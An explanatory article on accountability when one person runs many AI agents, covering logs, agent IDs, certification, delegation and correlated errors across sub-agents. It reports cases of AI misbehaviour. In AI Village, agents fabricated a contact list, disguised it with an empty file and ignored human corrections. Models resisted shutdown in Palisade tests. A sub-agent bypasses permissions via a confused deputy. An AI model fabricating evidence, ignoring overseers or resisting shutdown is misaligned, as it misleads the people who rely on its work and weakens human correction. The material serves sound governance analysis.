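# Accountability for AI agents when one person runs many of them

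## AI agents, agent instances and what accountability requires

Accountability for AI agents means settling who must explain an action that software took on someone's behalf, and who must bear the consequences if the action did harm. Companies and courts have long dealt with employees who make mistakes at work. Software agents differ because one person can start dozens of them on a single task, they make many decisions that nobody reviews, and most of them may have stopped running by the time anyone complains. Engineers, lawyers and governments have proposed identifiers for agents, limits on the permissions that one agent may hand to another, fuller records, and rules that make an organisation pay for harm regardless of which agent acted. These proposals all rely on a few terms that different fields use differently.

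### Models, agents and instances

An AI model is a trained program that turns an input into an output; a language model, for example, takes in text and produces text. An AI agent is a model together with software that lets it plan, use tools and act over many steps. According to Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, an agent differs from a chatbot because it deals directly with the outside world, such as a flight-booking website, as well as with its user. It can also adapt to loose instructions, while traditional software does a fixed job. Much of the difficulty with accountability comes from these loose instructions, because a person who asks an agent to arrange a business trip has not seen or approved the steps it will take.

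An agent instance is one running copy of an agent, with its own task, history, tools and memory. Chan and colleagues compare instances with the running processes of a computer program. A computer may store a program once and run it several times, and the operating system gives each run its own process number. Instances of an agent likewise share a model and the software around it, but they may work for different users and can behave differently, perhaps because one has read an email that the others haven't. An instance is an abstraction. One piece of hardware can handle requests from several instances in a single batch, so an investigator cannot identify an instance just by finding the machine it ran on.

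An agent can also split up a task and start other agents to do the parts. The first agent is called an orchestrator, and the agents it starts are called sub-agents. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) cites the developer's claim that the model Kimi K2.5 can direct up to 100 sub-agents on a complex task. Such agents are difficult even to count because they copy, split, merge and vanish.

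The principal is the person or organisation an agent acts for. The deployer is the organisation that puts the agent to use and sets its tools and permissions. The model vendor is the company that hosts the model the agent calls. A large technology company might fill all three roles, but more often they fall to different parties, each of which sees only part of what happened.

### An invented case: 400 invoices

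Suppose a clerk in a company's accounts department asks an orchestrator to clear 400 invoices. The orchestrator starts 20 sub-agents and divides the invoices among them. All 20 use the clerk's credentials, so the payment system cannot distinguish them from the clerk or from one another. Together they take 2,000 actions, an average of five per invoice, such as opening a document, checking it against an order or looking up a supplier.

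One sub-agent finds a forged letter in which a supplier appears to announce new bank details. The sub-agent accepts the letter as genuine and changes the supplier's entry in the company's files. Later, another sub-agent processes a genuine invoice from the same supplier, takes the account number from the altered entry and pays $50,000 to the forger. By the time the supplier asks where its money is, all 20 sub-agents have shut down.

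The company is the deployer. It is also the ultimate principal, because the clerk who gave the instruction was doing the company's work. A separate firm, the model vendor, hosts the model that every sub-agent called. No single sub-agent caused all of the harm. One changed the supplier entry but moved no money. Another made the payment, working from a genuine invoice and a supplier entry that looked correct.

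### Accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum

Researchers do not agree on what "accountability" means. Cranefield and Oren (2026), in *Designing for Accountable Agents*, report that a review of 217 articles about non-governmental organisations found 113 distinct conceptions of it. Much of the recent work on algorithms borrows a narrow definition from the political scientist Mark Bovens, who was writing about European Union officials in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). Bovens defines accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a person, such as a minister, or a body, such as a court or an audit office, and it need not have given the actor the job.

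Under Bovens's definition, the company in the invoice case would not be giving account if it published a statement about its lost $50,000, because the statement would go to the public at large and nobody would be entitled to question it. A spending cap on the sub-agents does not count either, because it is a control imposed beforehand and Bovens reserves accountability for explanation after the fact. He also requires that consequences be possible, whether or not anyone imposes them, because this possibility separates being held to account from volunteering information. He prefers the word "consequences" to "sanctions" because many ombudsmen have no formal power to punish and still obtain redress.

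An actor can be accountable to several forums for the same event. The head of finance may ask whether the clerk followed procedure, an auditor may ask whether the company's checks were adequate, and a court may ask who owes the supplier money. Bovens calls this the problem of many eyes. Each forum applies its own criteria and may well reach a different verdict.

All this assumes that the forum can find the actor. Helen Nissenbaum argued in her 1996 essay *Accountability in a Computerized Society* that computing makes the actor hard to find. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, restates the essay and applies it to machine learning. Nissenbaum followed the philosopher Joel Feinberg in holding that people deserve blame when their faulty action caused a harm, and she called people accountable when they step forward to answer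 for such a harm. She feared that computerised societies would produce more and more harms for which nobody stepped forward, and she identified four barriers to accountability.

The best-known accountability problem is "many hands". Several firms, teams, pieces of software and machines contribute to an outcome, and whoever is closest to the harm often did not make the decision that led to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) illustrates this with the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that gave massive overdoses to six patients in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. Software errors, poor testing, a bad interface and weak follow-up of accident reports all contributed, and the investigators found it hard to blame any one person.

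Nissenbaum's next barrier is treating "bugs" as a natural hazard of programming, so that errors no longer seem to be anyone's fault. Cooper and colleagues think that machine learning has made this excuse more plausible than it was in 1996, because every statistical model has some error rate. If a developer promises that a skin-cancer detector is 94 per cent accurate, they can dismiss any single wrong diagnosis as part of the expected 6 per cent. A model vendor could defend the accepted forgery in the same way. Another barrier is using the computer as a scapegoat, which Nissenbaum likened to blaming the bullet for a shooting. The last barrier is ownership without liability. Software companies keep an owner's rights but disclaim responsibility in the terms that users click to accept.

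Bovens describes four ways in which a forum can deal with the problem of many hands. It can hold the organisation to account as a single body, or make the person at the top answer for everyone below. It can make any one member answer for the whole, which is quick but, according to Bovens, hard to reconcile with modern ideas of guilt. Or it can judge each person by their own contribution. Bovens considers this last approach the most morally adequate, but it also needs the most information. With the 20 sub-agents, all of them would have stopped running by the time a forum had worked out what each one contributed, so it could not question or penalise them.

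Researchers disagree about whether software could be the actor in Bovens's sense. Cooper and colleagues hold that computer systems lack moral agency and so cannot carry blame. Cranefield and Oren still want software agents to take part in accountability. In their earthquake example, a human operator questions rescue robots about a late delivery. A robot explains that its rules did not allow it to request a new aerial map, and the operator changes the rule. When several drones later fail, the operator's supervisor traces the failures to the operator, who had postponed maintenance without asking a technician. The two positions conflict less than they appear to, because an agent can explain its actions and be corrected while a person remains answerable for the orders it followed. This works only if somebody can still question the agent or read the records it left.

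### Attribution, responsibility, liability and transparency

Four neighbouring terms often stand in for accountability, and a proposal that delivers one of them can seem to promise more than it does.

Attribution links an action to the agent instance, person or organisation behind it. In the invoice case, it would mean finding which of the 20 sub-agents changed the bank details. Computer security often calls this "accountability". The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, includes a definition of accountability as the property that an entity's actions can be traced uniquely to that entity. An engineer who promises "accountability" may therefore deliver only a trace, with no forum and no consequences. A trace can also end at the wrong person. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include staff of bodies behind China's national agent-identity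 scheme, points out that a straw principal, someone who merely lends a name, is a definite legal person but not the one actually responsible.

Responsibility can mean a duty to see that something happens, or a link between someone's conduct and an outcome that has already happened. The clerk had a duty to get the invoices cleared. Whether the clerk is also responsible for the loss depends on whether the clerk's conduct was causally connected to it, what the clerk could have known, and whether the clerk was free to act otherwise, which are the usual philosophical conditions listed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Even if these conditions are met, blame need not come first. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) separates answerability, the obligation to give one's reasons, from blameworthiness, and argues that an agent's principal owes an answer and is exposed to blame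 only if that answer fails. The clerk might have a good answer, for instance that the company had told staff to let the agents handle suppliers' letters.

Liability is a legal duty to bear the cost of a harm. A court might order the company to pay the supplier the $50,000 it still owes, even though the company has already lost money to the forger and nobody there meant any harm or broke a rule.

Transparency means that others can see what happened. The company could publish all 2,000 actions without anyone having to explain them to the supplier. He and colleagues make the same point about the courts, since someone could observe everything an anonymous actor does and still have no one to name as defendant.

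### Five questions, and what a system log can settle

He et al. note that Bovens and Nissenbaum developed their frameworks for people and organisations. When an official signs a decision, the signature shows who acted and usually in what capacity. An agent's action is not directly tied to a person in this way, so the investigator has to link the action to an agent and then the agent to a principal. To account for an agent's action, an organisation must therefore be able to say what was done, which instance did it, for whom, under what authority, and who answers for it.

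From an ordinary system log, the company in the invoice case can learn the time, username, operation and affected record for each entry.

| Question | What the log contains | Can the company answer? |
|---|---|---|
| What was done? | The time, operation and record for each of the 2,000 actions | Mostly |
| By which instance? | The clerk's username on every line | No |
| For whom? | The clerk's username again | Only by assumption |
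| Under what authority? | The permissions of the clerk's account, at best | In part |
| Who answers for it? | Nothing | No |

The log only partly answers "what was done" because it records a change of bank details and a payment, but not the letter the sub-agent read or its grounds for accepting it. Protecting the log better would not supply the missing information. A Tampere University course page warns that a log may protect its stored entries and still contain entries that someone manipulated before they were stored. If the sub-agent had written "supplier's letter verified" in a comment field, the log would preserve those words whether or not any check took place.

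The log is misleading about whom the agent was acting for. Chan and colleagues observe that when a service requires a login, an agent's actions are attributed to the user by default. Anyone reading this log would conclude that the clerk typed in the forger's account number. The same default hides others who may have had a part in what happened. Chan and colleagues mention managers who review an agent's actions and the corporation that employs the user.

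Authority is harder to establish. The clerk's account had permission both to change bank details and to make payments, so all 2,000 actions were within its permissions. But the clerk had asked for invoices to be cleared, and it is doubtful that this included changing a supplier's entry because of a letter. To settle this, the company would need the clerk's request to the orchestrator and the orchestrator's instructions to the sub-agent, neither of which an ordinary log contains.

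A company can learn exactly which sub-agent accepted the forgery by recording an instance number on every line of its log. But no log can determine who must explain the loss from the payment and compensate for it. The company has to find that person or body in its own rules, a contract or the law.

Four views have formed about what accountability should be based on. The identity view is that each agent instance should have a verifiable identifier that can lead to a person or company, and Chan and colleagues describe the infrastructure this would need. The authority view is that there should be a provable chain of permissions from the principal down to the sub-agent that acted, in which no link can grant more than it received. The records view is that there should be a full history of who and what contributed to an outcome. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) would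 use this history to calculate a weight of responsibility between 0 and 1 for each party in the deployment chain. The liability view is that an organisation should be liable regardless of which agent acted. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) cites a precedent in corporate law, which holds the firm liable as a single legal entity rather than its individual employees.

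## Why many agents per person are harder to account for than one model

The four views would have little to disagree about if the clerk had used one model and read everything it produced. Suppose the clerk pastes the supplier's letter into a chatbot and asks whether it looks genuine. The chatbot replies that it does, and the clerk changes the bank details by hand and makes the payment. The company can answer all five questions. The clerk acted for the company, using permissions it had given to the clerk by name. One version of one vendor's model contributed a paragraph of text, which the clerk read and could have rejected. People might still argue over whether the vendor should share the loss, but they would agree on what happened.

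This arrangement is breaking down because agents run for longer before a person looks at their work, and one person can run more of them. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, measured how long its programming agent Claude Code works before stopping. Among the longest sessions, the time rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in three months. The rise was smooth across several model releases, so Anthropic doubts that better models explain all of it.

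### Agents registered and agents running

The largest published count of agents per person is also the least informative, because it measures registrations rather than agents in use. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that became famous in January 2026, advertised 1.5 million registered agents. The cloud security company Wiz found the site's database open to anyone, and its report *Hacking Moltbook* puts the number of human owners at only about 17,000, an average of 88 agents each. The ratio is good evidence that identities are easy to create, since the site set no limit on how fast someone could register and one person could create millions of agents with a simple loop. But the site had no way to check whether an "agent" was a model or a human with a script. A few owners may account for most of the total, and nobody knows how many of the agents were running at any moment.

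The best figure for agents at work comes from Anthropic. According to Soni, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* (2026), about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on the company's main internal platform at any one time in August 2026. Agents on the platform made more than a billion decisions that month, or roughly 45 an hour for each of the 30,000. New instances probably replaced those that finished, so the total number that ran during the month was probably higher. The figure covers a whole platform, so it doesn't show how many agents each person ran, and an AI developer probably uses agents far more heavily than most companies do.

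The developer of Kimi K2.5 advertises 100 sub-agents, but this is a different measure, the maximum for a single task. Few companies come near it. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed account of ordinary practice in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, which the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government. They consulted insurers, financial firms, online marketplaces and start-ups in mid-2026 and found that companies had plenty of agents but rarely connected them on purpose. Programming was the exception, since coding tools already start worker agents to do parts of a task in parallel. The clerk with 20 sub-agents is therefore working in a way that most accounts departments don't yet, but that many programmers do every day.

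### Instances that vanish and credentials that hide them

An employee who makes a mistake can usually explain it later, but a sub-agent stops running when it finishes its invoices, and its context disappears unless someone has arranged to save it. The context is everything the model could read when it acted, such as the orchestrator's instructions, the forged letter and any search results. The company could show the same letter to a new instance of the model, but that instance would have no memory of the first one's work, so any explanation it offered would be a guess. It might not even repeat the mistake, because a model can respond differently to identical inputs.

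As Reid and colleagues describe, the information needed to reconstruct an event is split across the contexts of all the agents that took part, so saving one context would not be enough. In the invoice case, one context held the reason for trusting the letter and another held the reason for making the payment.

Agents can also run for too long. If the orchestrator crashes after starting its 20 sub-agents, they may carry on working unsupervised, without anyone knowing. Reid and colleagues recommend that a shutdown pass down to every sub-agent and that each instance have a time limit. These precautions are sensible, but a time limit also means that instances will be gone when an investigator arrives, so a company that sets one has to save their contexts first.

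Reid and colleagues describe three ways an organisation can identify the agent at fault but still fail to connect it to a responsible person. The agent may use an account that several people share or that belongs to nobody. It may serve several people, with no record in the log of whose task it was doing. Or the company may never have linked its agents to named owners. They think existing identity technology can close all three gaps, at least inside one organisation.

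Sharing credentials is a more serious problem among copies of an agent than among people. When 20 employees share a password, an investigator can still ask who was on shift, who remembers the action and whose writing style a note resembles. Twenty sub-agents with the same model and instructions were all running at the same time and would all write similar notes, so without an instance number in the log, the investigator has very little evidence of which one acted.

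Even a separate credential for each agent does not prove which agent acted, because someone else may have used it. Moltbook gave every agent its own secret token, but the open database exposed all of them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* explains that anyone with a valid token could act as the agent it belonged to, which made attribution ambiguous. Wiz's researchers also managed to edit existing posts, so neither the name on a post nor its content was reliable evidence of what an agent had written.

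### Two expected errors, and why copies change the odds

When agents take many actions, mistakes are likely even if each action is reliable. Suppose, for illustration, that a sub-agent gets one action in a thousand wrong. Processing 400 invoices, with five actions each, takes 2,000 actions, so the expected number of errors is two. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.999^2,000, or about 86 per cent. For a single invoice, the chance is about 0.5 per cent. A clerk who tried the same agent on a few invoices would therefore have learned little about how likely an error is across 400.

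"Independent" means that an error by one sub-agent doesn't change how likely the others are to err. This is doubtful for copies of the same model. If something in the model or its instructions leads one sub-agent to trust any letter with a convincing letterhead, the other 19 will tend to trust such letters too. Reid and colleagues count this among the new difficulties because a single flaw can recur across a whole population of agents, which has no parallel among employees who think for themselves.

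In an extreme case, the 20 sub-agents split the 2,000 actions equally, each goes through the same 100 steps, and at any given step either all of them err or none do. There are then only 100 independent chances of an error, but each error happens 20 times.

| | Errors independent | All 20 copies err together |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of errors | 2 | 2 |
| Chance of at least one error | 86% | 10% |
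| Average number of errors when there are any | 2.3 | 21 |

The average is the same in both cases, but with independent errors the company would find a mistake or two after most batches and learn to look for them. With identical errors, about nine batches in ten would be perfect and the tenth would contain 20 or more mistakes, so a string of clean batches would be weak evidence that the next was safe. Real agents fall between the two columns because they read different documents and their outputs vary by chance.

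Using a different model as a check helps less than one might hope. Reid and colleagues cite a comparison of more than 350 language models by Kim and colleagues, in which two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. Copies of one model presumably agree even more often. Suppose the company requires a second sub-agent to approve every change of bank details, and each sub-agent accepts one forged letter in ten. If their errors are independent, one forgery in a hundred gets past both. If both accept the same forgeries, one in ten still gets through, and the company's records will show two approvals for each.

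Shared errors also change where an investigator should look. When all 20 sub-agents would have accepted the letter, it hardly matters which one received it. The fault lies in something they had in common, which could be the vendor's model, the company's standing instructions or the way the clerk phrased the task, and each of these comes from a different party. Other companies using the same model may be losing money to the same forger in the same week, and none can see this from its own records.

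### Harm from actions that were each permitted

A batch can also go wrong even if no single action is an error. Suppose each of the 20 sub-agents checks the company's bank balance in the morning, finds $2 million there, and pays invoices worth $150,000. Every invoice is genuine, and the balance is enough to cover each sub-agent's payments. But together the sub-agents try to spend $3 million, so the company cannot pay its staff.

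Reid and colleagues give three reasons why an investigation may fail to find the cause of an outcome. The record may be incomplete. It may be complete but contain so many steps that nobody can tell which was decisive. Or there may have been no decisive step, because the harm came from the interaction of many reasonable actions. They call this last case diffuse causation and conclude that such an outcome can be attributed only to the participating agents as a group. Better records would let the company see that its sub-agents had overspent together, but not single out one of them as the cause.

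The number of possible interactions grows much faster than the number of agents. With an orchestrator and 20 sub-agents, each of the 21 agents could communicate with 20 others. Counting each pair once gives 21 × 20 ÷ 2 = 210 channels. With 100 sub-agents, there are 5,050. A company can cut the 210 channels to 20 by routing every message through the orchestrator, which leaves an investigator far fewer channels to search.

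But agents also affect each other through whatever they share. The two sub-agents behind the $50,000 payment never exchanged a message. Only the altered supplier entry linked them, so a record of messages would not show the connection.

Reid and colleagues describe a case from AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a group chat and files. In mid-2025, four agents were organising an event when one of them, OpenAI's o3, made up a contact list of 93 people and asked another agent, Claude Sonnet, to look it up. Claude Sonnet created an empty file whose name suggested it was an export of the list, and the agents then treated the file as proof that the list existed. They searched for the list over four days, and each worked on the search for more than eight hours, although humans repeatedly told them it didn't exist.

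Although the humans could read what the agents had done, it is still hard to say which step caused the waste. One agent invented the list, another made it look real, and all four ignored corrections. The mistake spread even though the agents came from different developers, which is evidence against relying on a mixture of models for safety.

### Delegation several steps deep

Each time one agent passes a task to another, some of the original request can get lost. Reid and colleagues illustrate this with a contractor who asks a company chatbot for a trip to a conference in Sydney. The chatbot passes the request to a booking agent in plain text and leaves out who is travelling and from where. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive from head office, which is usually true, and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. If the booking agent had required a form with a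 field for the departure airport, it would have found the field empty and asked.

Later agents in a chain seldom correct earlier agents' mistakes. Reid and colleagues cite a study by Barrak of a chain in which one agent planned, another carried out the plan and a third criticised the result. A flawed initial plan was the best single predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of the errors they inherited. So in a long chain, the agent that visibly does the damage is often not the one that made the original mistake.

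Delegation can also allow a request to succeed when it should have been refused. Suppose the company lets some sub-agents read letters and lets others edit supplier records, so that no letter can lead directly to a change of bank details. The sub-agent that reads the forgery could ask an editing sub-agent to make the change, and the log would show an authorised sub-agent making an authorised edit. Computer security researchers call this the confused deputy problem, in which a party without permission gets its way by asking one that has it. The problem is much older than language models, but Reid and colleagues consider models especially prone to it because their training does not generally teach them to question the authority behind an instruction.

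### Chains that cross organisations

Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers by the least governance that any two interacting agents share. Under singular governance, one organisation controls all the agents and can inspect or stop any of them. Under federated governance, several organisations put their agents into a shared environment and accept common rules, as sellers do on an online marketplace. In open environments, agents meet on the public internet with no central authority, and each has to treat the others as strangers.

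The invoice case belongs to the singular tier even though a separate vendor hosts the model, because Reid and colleagues treat an organisation and its vendor as jointly deploying one agent. It would become federated if the supplier sent its invoices through its own agent on a trading platform that both companies had joined. If the forged letter came from an unknown agent by email, the company would be dealing with an open environment, perhaps without realising it. Reid and colleagues warn that a company can put its system in the wrong tier by assuming that it is dealing with a human. Once a customer or supplier starts using an agent, the system contains an agent that the company does not govern.

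Evidence is lost at every boundary between organisations, because each one's logs and identity system normally stop at its own edge and neither side can examine the configuration of the other's agents. The records that do cross may mean different things on each side. One company might label a payment "authorised" when a manager has approved it, and the other when software has checked its format. Boundaries also make mistakes harder to undo. Under singular governance, the company can restore the old supplier entry in a moment, but once the $50,000 has left its account, getting it back requires the cooperation of a bank or a court, which work far more slowly than the agents did.

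A company also has less power to prevent harm from agents it doesn't run, and least when those agents belong to strangers. It can give each of its own agents a separate credential whenever it likes. It can get its partners to do the same only through an agreement or a platform's rules, and strangers only if enough people adopt a common standard.

### What counts as one agent

These mechanisms all depend on knowing what counts as one agent, so that we can say there were 21 of them. Arbel and colleagues argue that this is far from obvious and illustrate the problem with a story set in 2030. A man's phone offers to speed up his home internet connection, and he taps "Yes". A Claude agent makes 17 copies of itself. Some of the copies consult a service that runs on a GPT model. A cluster of small Qwen models probes the router and nearby access points, and Alexa, which runs his house, coordinates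 with them all. Twenty minutes later, Alexa tells him that his connection can be 60 per cent faster.

Three months later, the FBI arrives because his home network has been using other people's connections, including a defence contractor's. Some agent had got in with default passwords. The Qwen agents, which stopped running long ago, had consulted MeshBoost, a crowd-sourced network-mapping service with its own AIs. The logs show that something calling itself "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)" approved one of the routes, but nobody says that agent is theirs. Arbel and colleagues ask how many AI actors there were. The original Claude and its 17 copies might count as one agent, because they started out identical, or as 18, because each had its own task and memory. The Qwen models might be agents too, or only tools of the others.

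One way to divide the problem is into thin and thick identity. Thin identity ties every action by an AI to a human principal. Thick identity distinguishes AI agents from one another as actors in their own right, by sorting them into lasting units, each with stable and coherent goals.

Thin identity, the more familiar aim, links an agent to the person or company behind it. Arbel and colleagues compare it with the rules that require banks to verify who their customers are. It would tell the FBI who was behind the Claude agent in the log. The name "Claude" isn't enough, since any agent could use it, and it doesn't establish that Anthropic ordered the intrusion. Someone outside Anthropic might have removed the safeguards from a GPT model and used it to direct a group of Qwen agents, which then tricked a Claude agent into taking part. Arbel and colleagues expect people to hide such links on purpose.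 Even careful users risk being sued over their agents, so they have some reason to keep them untraceable, and starting another instance is much easier than stealing an identity or setting up a shell company.

Thick identity matters only if there is some point in holding the AI itself to account. Arbel and colleagues think there is, because a principal can't foresee or watch everything an agent does, and obstructing an agent's goals could deter it when penalising its owner would not. To show that the penalty must fall on the right target, they imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty, whose misdeeds always get blamed on Anna. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will never deter Betty. If the twins are content as long as either of them succeeds, Anna will willingly confess to what Betty did, and the law has to treat them as a single agent. Similarly, penalising one of the 18 Claudes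 would be pointless if the other 17 were pursuing the same goal.

It is hard to tell whether a group of agents is working together, because agents built on different models may work towards one goal and copies of a single model may work against each other. An agent's model, instructions and memory can also be replaced bit by bit until nothing of the original is left. Nobody can yet read a model's goals from its internal numbers, and two instances may behave alike for different reasons.

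Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research of whether models would let themselves be shut down. Models that already resisted did so more often when their instructions said that the computer held the only copy of them. Arbel and colleagues infer that some models care about what happens to their copies. The evidence for this seems weak, because a sentence in a prompt can change a model's behaviour without revealing any settled attitude to copies.

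Others reject the aim. Arbel and colleagues quote the legal scholar Jack Balkin, who wrote in 2015 that the key question for the law was how to divide rights and duties among human beings. Reid and colleagues hold that an AI cannot be sanctioned or made to answer for its actions. If Balkin and Reid and colleagues are right, nobody has to settle how many agents there were before deciding who pays. In the invoice case, the supplier's claim is against the company whether the 20 sub-agents count as 20 agents or one.

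The company would still have to decide what to count as one agent for its own purposes. To find out which instance accepted the letter, it has to tell instances apart. To stop the mistake recurring, it has to treat all copies with the same model and instructions as one agent, because correcting one instance would achieve nothing. Arbel and colleagues want a general answer that also works for deterrence, and they propose placing agents inside a new type of company with human owners.

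### Large firms and automated trading

A sceptic might say that these problems are not new and that the law already copes with them in large organisations. A bank with 50,000 employees also acts through people who follow orders passed down through several layers of management, leave before anyone investigates and cause losses that none of them intended. Arbel and colleagues themselves note that a corporation can be liable for an employee's wrongdoing even when nobody can identify the employee.

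Reid and colleagues accept that organisations have long managed imperfect workers by limiting permissions, keeping audit trails, checking suppliers and preventing any one person from both starting and approving an important transaction. Shared passwords, garbled instructions, harm from many small contributions and poor records between firms are old problems, and old remedies partly solve them.

The comparison between agents and employees is weakest where it depends on employees being separate people. Requiring two people to approve a payment works because the second may notice what the first missed, and two copies of one model offer much less of that protection. Firms also take on staff slowly and keep records of them. An accounts department hiring 20 temporary workers would need a budget, contracts and a payroll listing all 20 names, while a clerk there could start 20 sub-agents with one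 instruction and have no such list. A temporary worker may also worry about dismissal, a bad reference or a lawsuit, none of which can happen to an agent instance that ends with its task.

Automated trading is a closer parallel, because trading programs are fast and easy to copy. Reid and colleagues mention retail systems that change prices many times a day in response to competitors, and advertising auctions that finish within milliseconds, so speed alone is not new. But each of these programs does one narrow kind of task in a marketplace whose operator sets the terms for all participants. An agent that reads letters, edits supplier records and pays invoices works at a similar pace under procedures designed for humans. A manager who would have had days to question a clerk's change of bank details may have only a few seconds when an agent makes the change.

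An agent that learns its own strategy can also be hard to account for, even when only one copy is running and a person has time to watch it. Arbel and colleagues cite an experiment by David Byrd in which agents that had learned to trade shares began to inflate prices and then sell, although nobody had asked them to. If a program with fixed rules did this, an investigator could find the rule and the person who wrote it, but there may be no such rule behind a learned strategy.

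## The case for giving every agent instance its own identity

The log in the invoice case records 2,000 actions under one username. Supporters of the identity view would start by giving the orchestrator and each of its 20 sub-agents its own identifier. They argue that holding anyone to account means asking about an action, stopping it or getting compensation for it, and that all three are hard when nobody can tell which copy of the agent acted.

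To find out why a sub-agent accepted the forged letter, the company needs that sub-agent's context. If the company saved all 20 contexts, someone could search them for the letter, but two sub-agents might have read it and only one changed the bank details. Stopping one sub-agent is even harder, because all 20 use the clerk's credentials and the payment system can't block one without blocking the others and the clerk.

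Copies of an agent often work for different people. A vendor may run the same shopping agent for thousands of customers, and if one copy orders goods and never pays, the seller has to know which instance it was, not just which agent, to find the right customer. When all the instances work for one company, a supplier with a claim against that company doesn't need to know which instance paid a forger.

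Reid and colleagues advise organisations to give agents IDs that distinguish individual instances, not only models or types of agent. They would link each ID to a named owner who oversees the agent's configuration and behaviour. They would also stop agents from using shared credentials or their principal's.

### Identity binding, certification and agent IDs

Chan and colleagues divide the necessary infrastructure into three parts. Identity binding links an agent to a legal person, certification lets others check claims about the agent, and the agent ID identifies the instance and can hold the results of the other two.

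Identity binding means authenticating a person or company, as a bank does when it checks a new customer's passport, and then linking that legal identity to an agent instance or its actions. A login system can verify a clerk without being able to connect a payment to one of the clerk's 20 sub-agents, and a unique number for each sub-agent doesn't help an outsider much if it leads to a made-up name. Chan and colleagues compare binding to the use of number plates, where a plate identifies a car and a registry links the car to a driver. The name can stay private if a trusted intermediary holds it and releases it when someone needs it for a legal claim.

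Existing logins do part of this job, but some identify the user only by a pseudonym, and they don't identify anyone else, such as an insurer that has agreed to cover an agent's mistakes. Chan and colleagues doubt that anyone could link every mouse click to an agent, so a binding may have to cover groups of actions. In the invoice case, one binding per sub-agent would be enough to separate the change of bank details from the payment.

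A certificate describes what an agent is like rather than who is behind it. It might state which tools the agent can use, how much it may do without approval, or how it handles confidential data. Anyone relying on the certificate has to check that the claim is true and that the certificate belongs to the instance they are dealing with. The issuer needs a way to revoke it, because the claim may become false within hours. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an auditor who searches an agent's history for planted instructions, finds none and adds a certificate to its ID. A sub-agent could pass this check and open the forged letter a minute later. The sub-agent that made the payment would have passed even after paying, because it never saw the letter.

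A certificate is also worth little if its issuer does no checking. Chan and colleagues cite research on TRUSTe, later renamed TrustARC, a company that certified websites' privacy policies. Connolly and colleagues found in 2014 that it often did none of the checks it claimed to do. Edelman reported in 2009 that websites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than websites without one. Economists call this adverse selection, because the sites that visitors would otherwise distrust are the most attracted to a certificate, and a lax issuer gives one to all of them. The evidence concerns websites, but the operator of an unreliable agent would have the same reason to want a certificate. Chan and colleagues suggest supervising the certifiers and making them disclose how they check.

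Operators often vouch for their own agents. Under A2A, Google's protocol for communication between agents, an operator publishes an "Agent Card" that lists the agent's name and skills. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) points out that the operator can sign the card but no third party confirms its contents.

The agent ID combines an identifier with information about the instance, such as its certificates, its legal owner and any earlier incidents. In the simplest version that Chan and colleagues propose, the identifier has one part for the system and another for the instance. The orchestrator in the invoice case might be "invoices-v3:00" and its sub-agents "invoices-v3:01" to "invoices-v3:20". The company can use the number after the colon to pick out one sub-agent, and the name before it to find every copy with the same model and instructions, much as a manufacturer uses serial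 numbers to recall a faulty product.

### Forged and stolen IDs

An identifier in a request proves nothing by itself, since anyone can copy it. Chan and colleagues describe three attacks. Someone could alter an ID on its way to the recipient, invent an ID and claim that a trusted deployer issued it, or attach a genuine ID to their own agent. Encrypted connections, like those between a browser and a bank's website, prevent people from altering an ID in transit. If the deployer digitally signs the IDs it issues, recipients can detect invented ones. To stop people from reusing a genuine ID, the deployer has to link it cryptographically to what the instance sends, so that a copy is useless to any other agent.

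A thief who obtains the secret key as well as the ID can still get past these safeguards. The company's log would then point to an innocent sub-agent, or a stranger's agent could send spam in the company's name. Chan and colleagues warn that people who rely too heavily on IDs may accuse innocent users who lack the expertise to show that the system failed. They conclude that an ID should not be an investigator's only evidence. An owner could also lend an ID, or use it to buy something for a person who couldn't get one, as adults buy alcohol for minors. These objections limit what an ID can prove, but they hardly justify keeping the present arrangement, because the clerk's username proves less and anyone who steals the password can use it.

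### Linking sub-agents to the agent that started them

An agent can start sub-agents through several companies, so each sub-agent's ID also has to record which agent started it. Chan and colleagues imagine a user whose agent starts several sub-agents, perhaps through different companies, and has each of them make fraudulent phone calls. The telephone company stores each sub-agent's ID with the record of the call. When victims complain, the police use the stored ID to trace the call to the sub-agent, then to the agent that started it, and then to the user. If the original agent's ID also links to its other sub-agents, the police can find them all from a single complaint.

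The identifiers in common use do not form such a chain. An API key is a secret string that gives a program access to an online service, and an OAuth token lets software act in a user's account without the password. Chan and colleagues explain that each applies to one service at a time.

| Identifier | What it identifies | Why it cannot link the sub-agents |
|---|---|---|
| IP address | An internet connection | It can change, and several people may share it |
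| API key | A user or device, for one service | The next service issues a different key |
| OAuth token | Software with access to a user's account on one service | It has no link to other services or to the agent that started the sub-agent |
| Username | The account holder | It is the same for every instance that person runs |

The police might still solve the case without agent IDs. If the telephone company kept IP addresses, they could ask internet providers who had been using them. Chan and colleagues concede that in this example IDs might only save time. IDs wouldn't help if the scammer chose a deployer that doesn't issue them, or ran the agents without a deployer, unless the telephone company refused to connect agents without IDs. A user can also hide the connection between instances by copying the text from one into a new one, which the deployer will treat as unrelated. Deployers could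 look for copying by comparing the inputs of a user's instances, but this is so intrusive that Chan and colleagues suggest it may suit only high-stakes uses.

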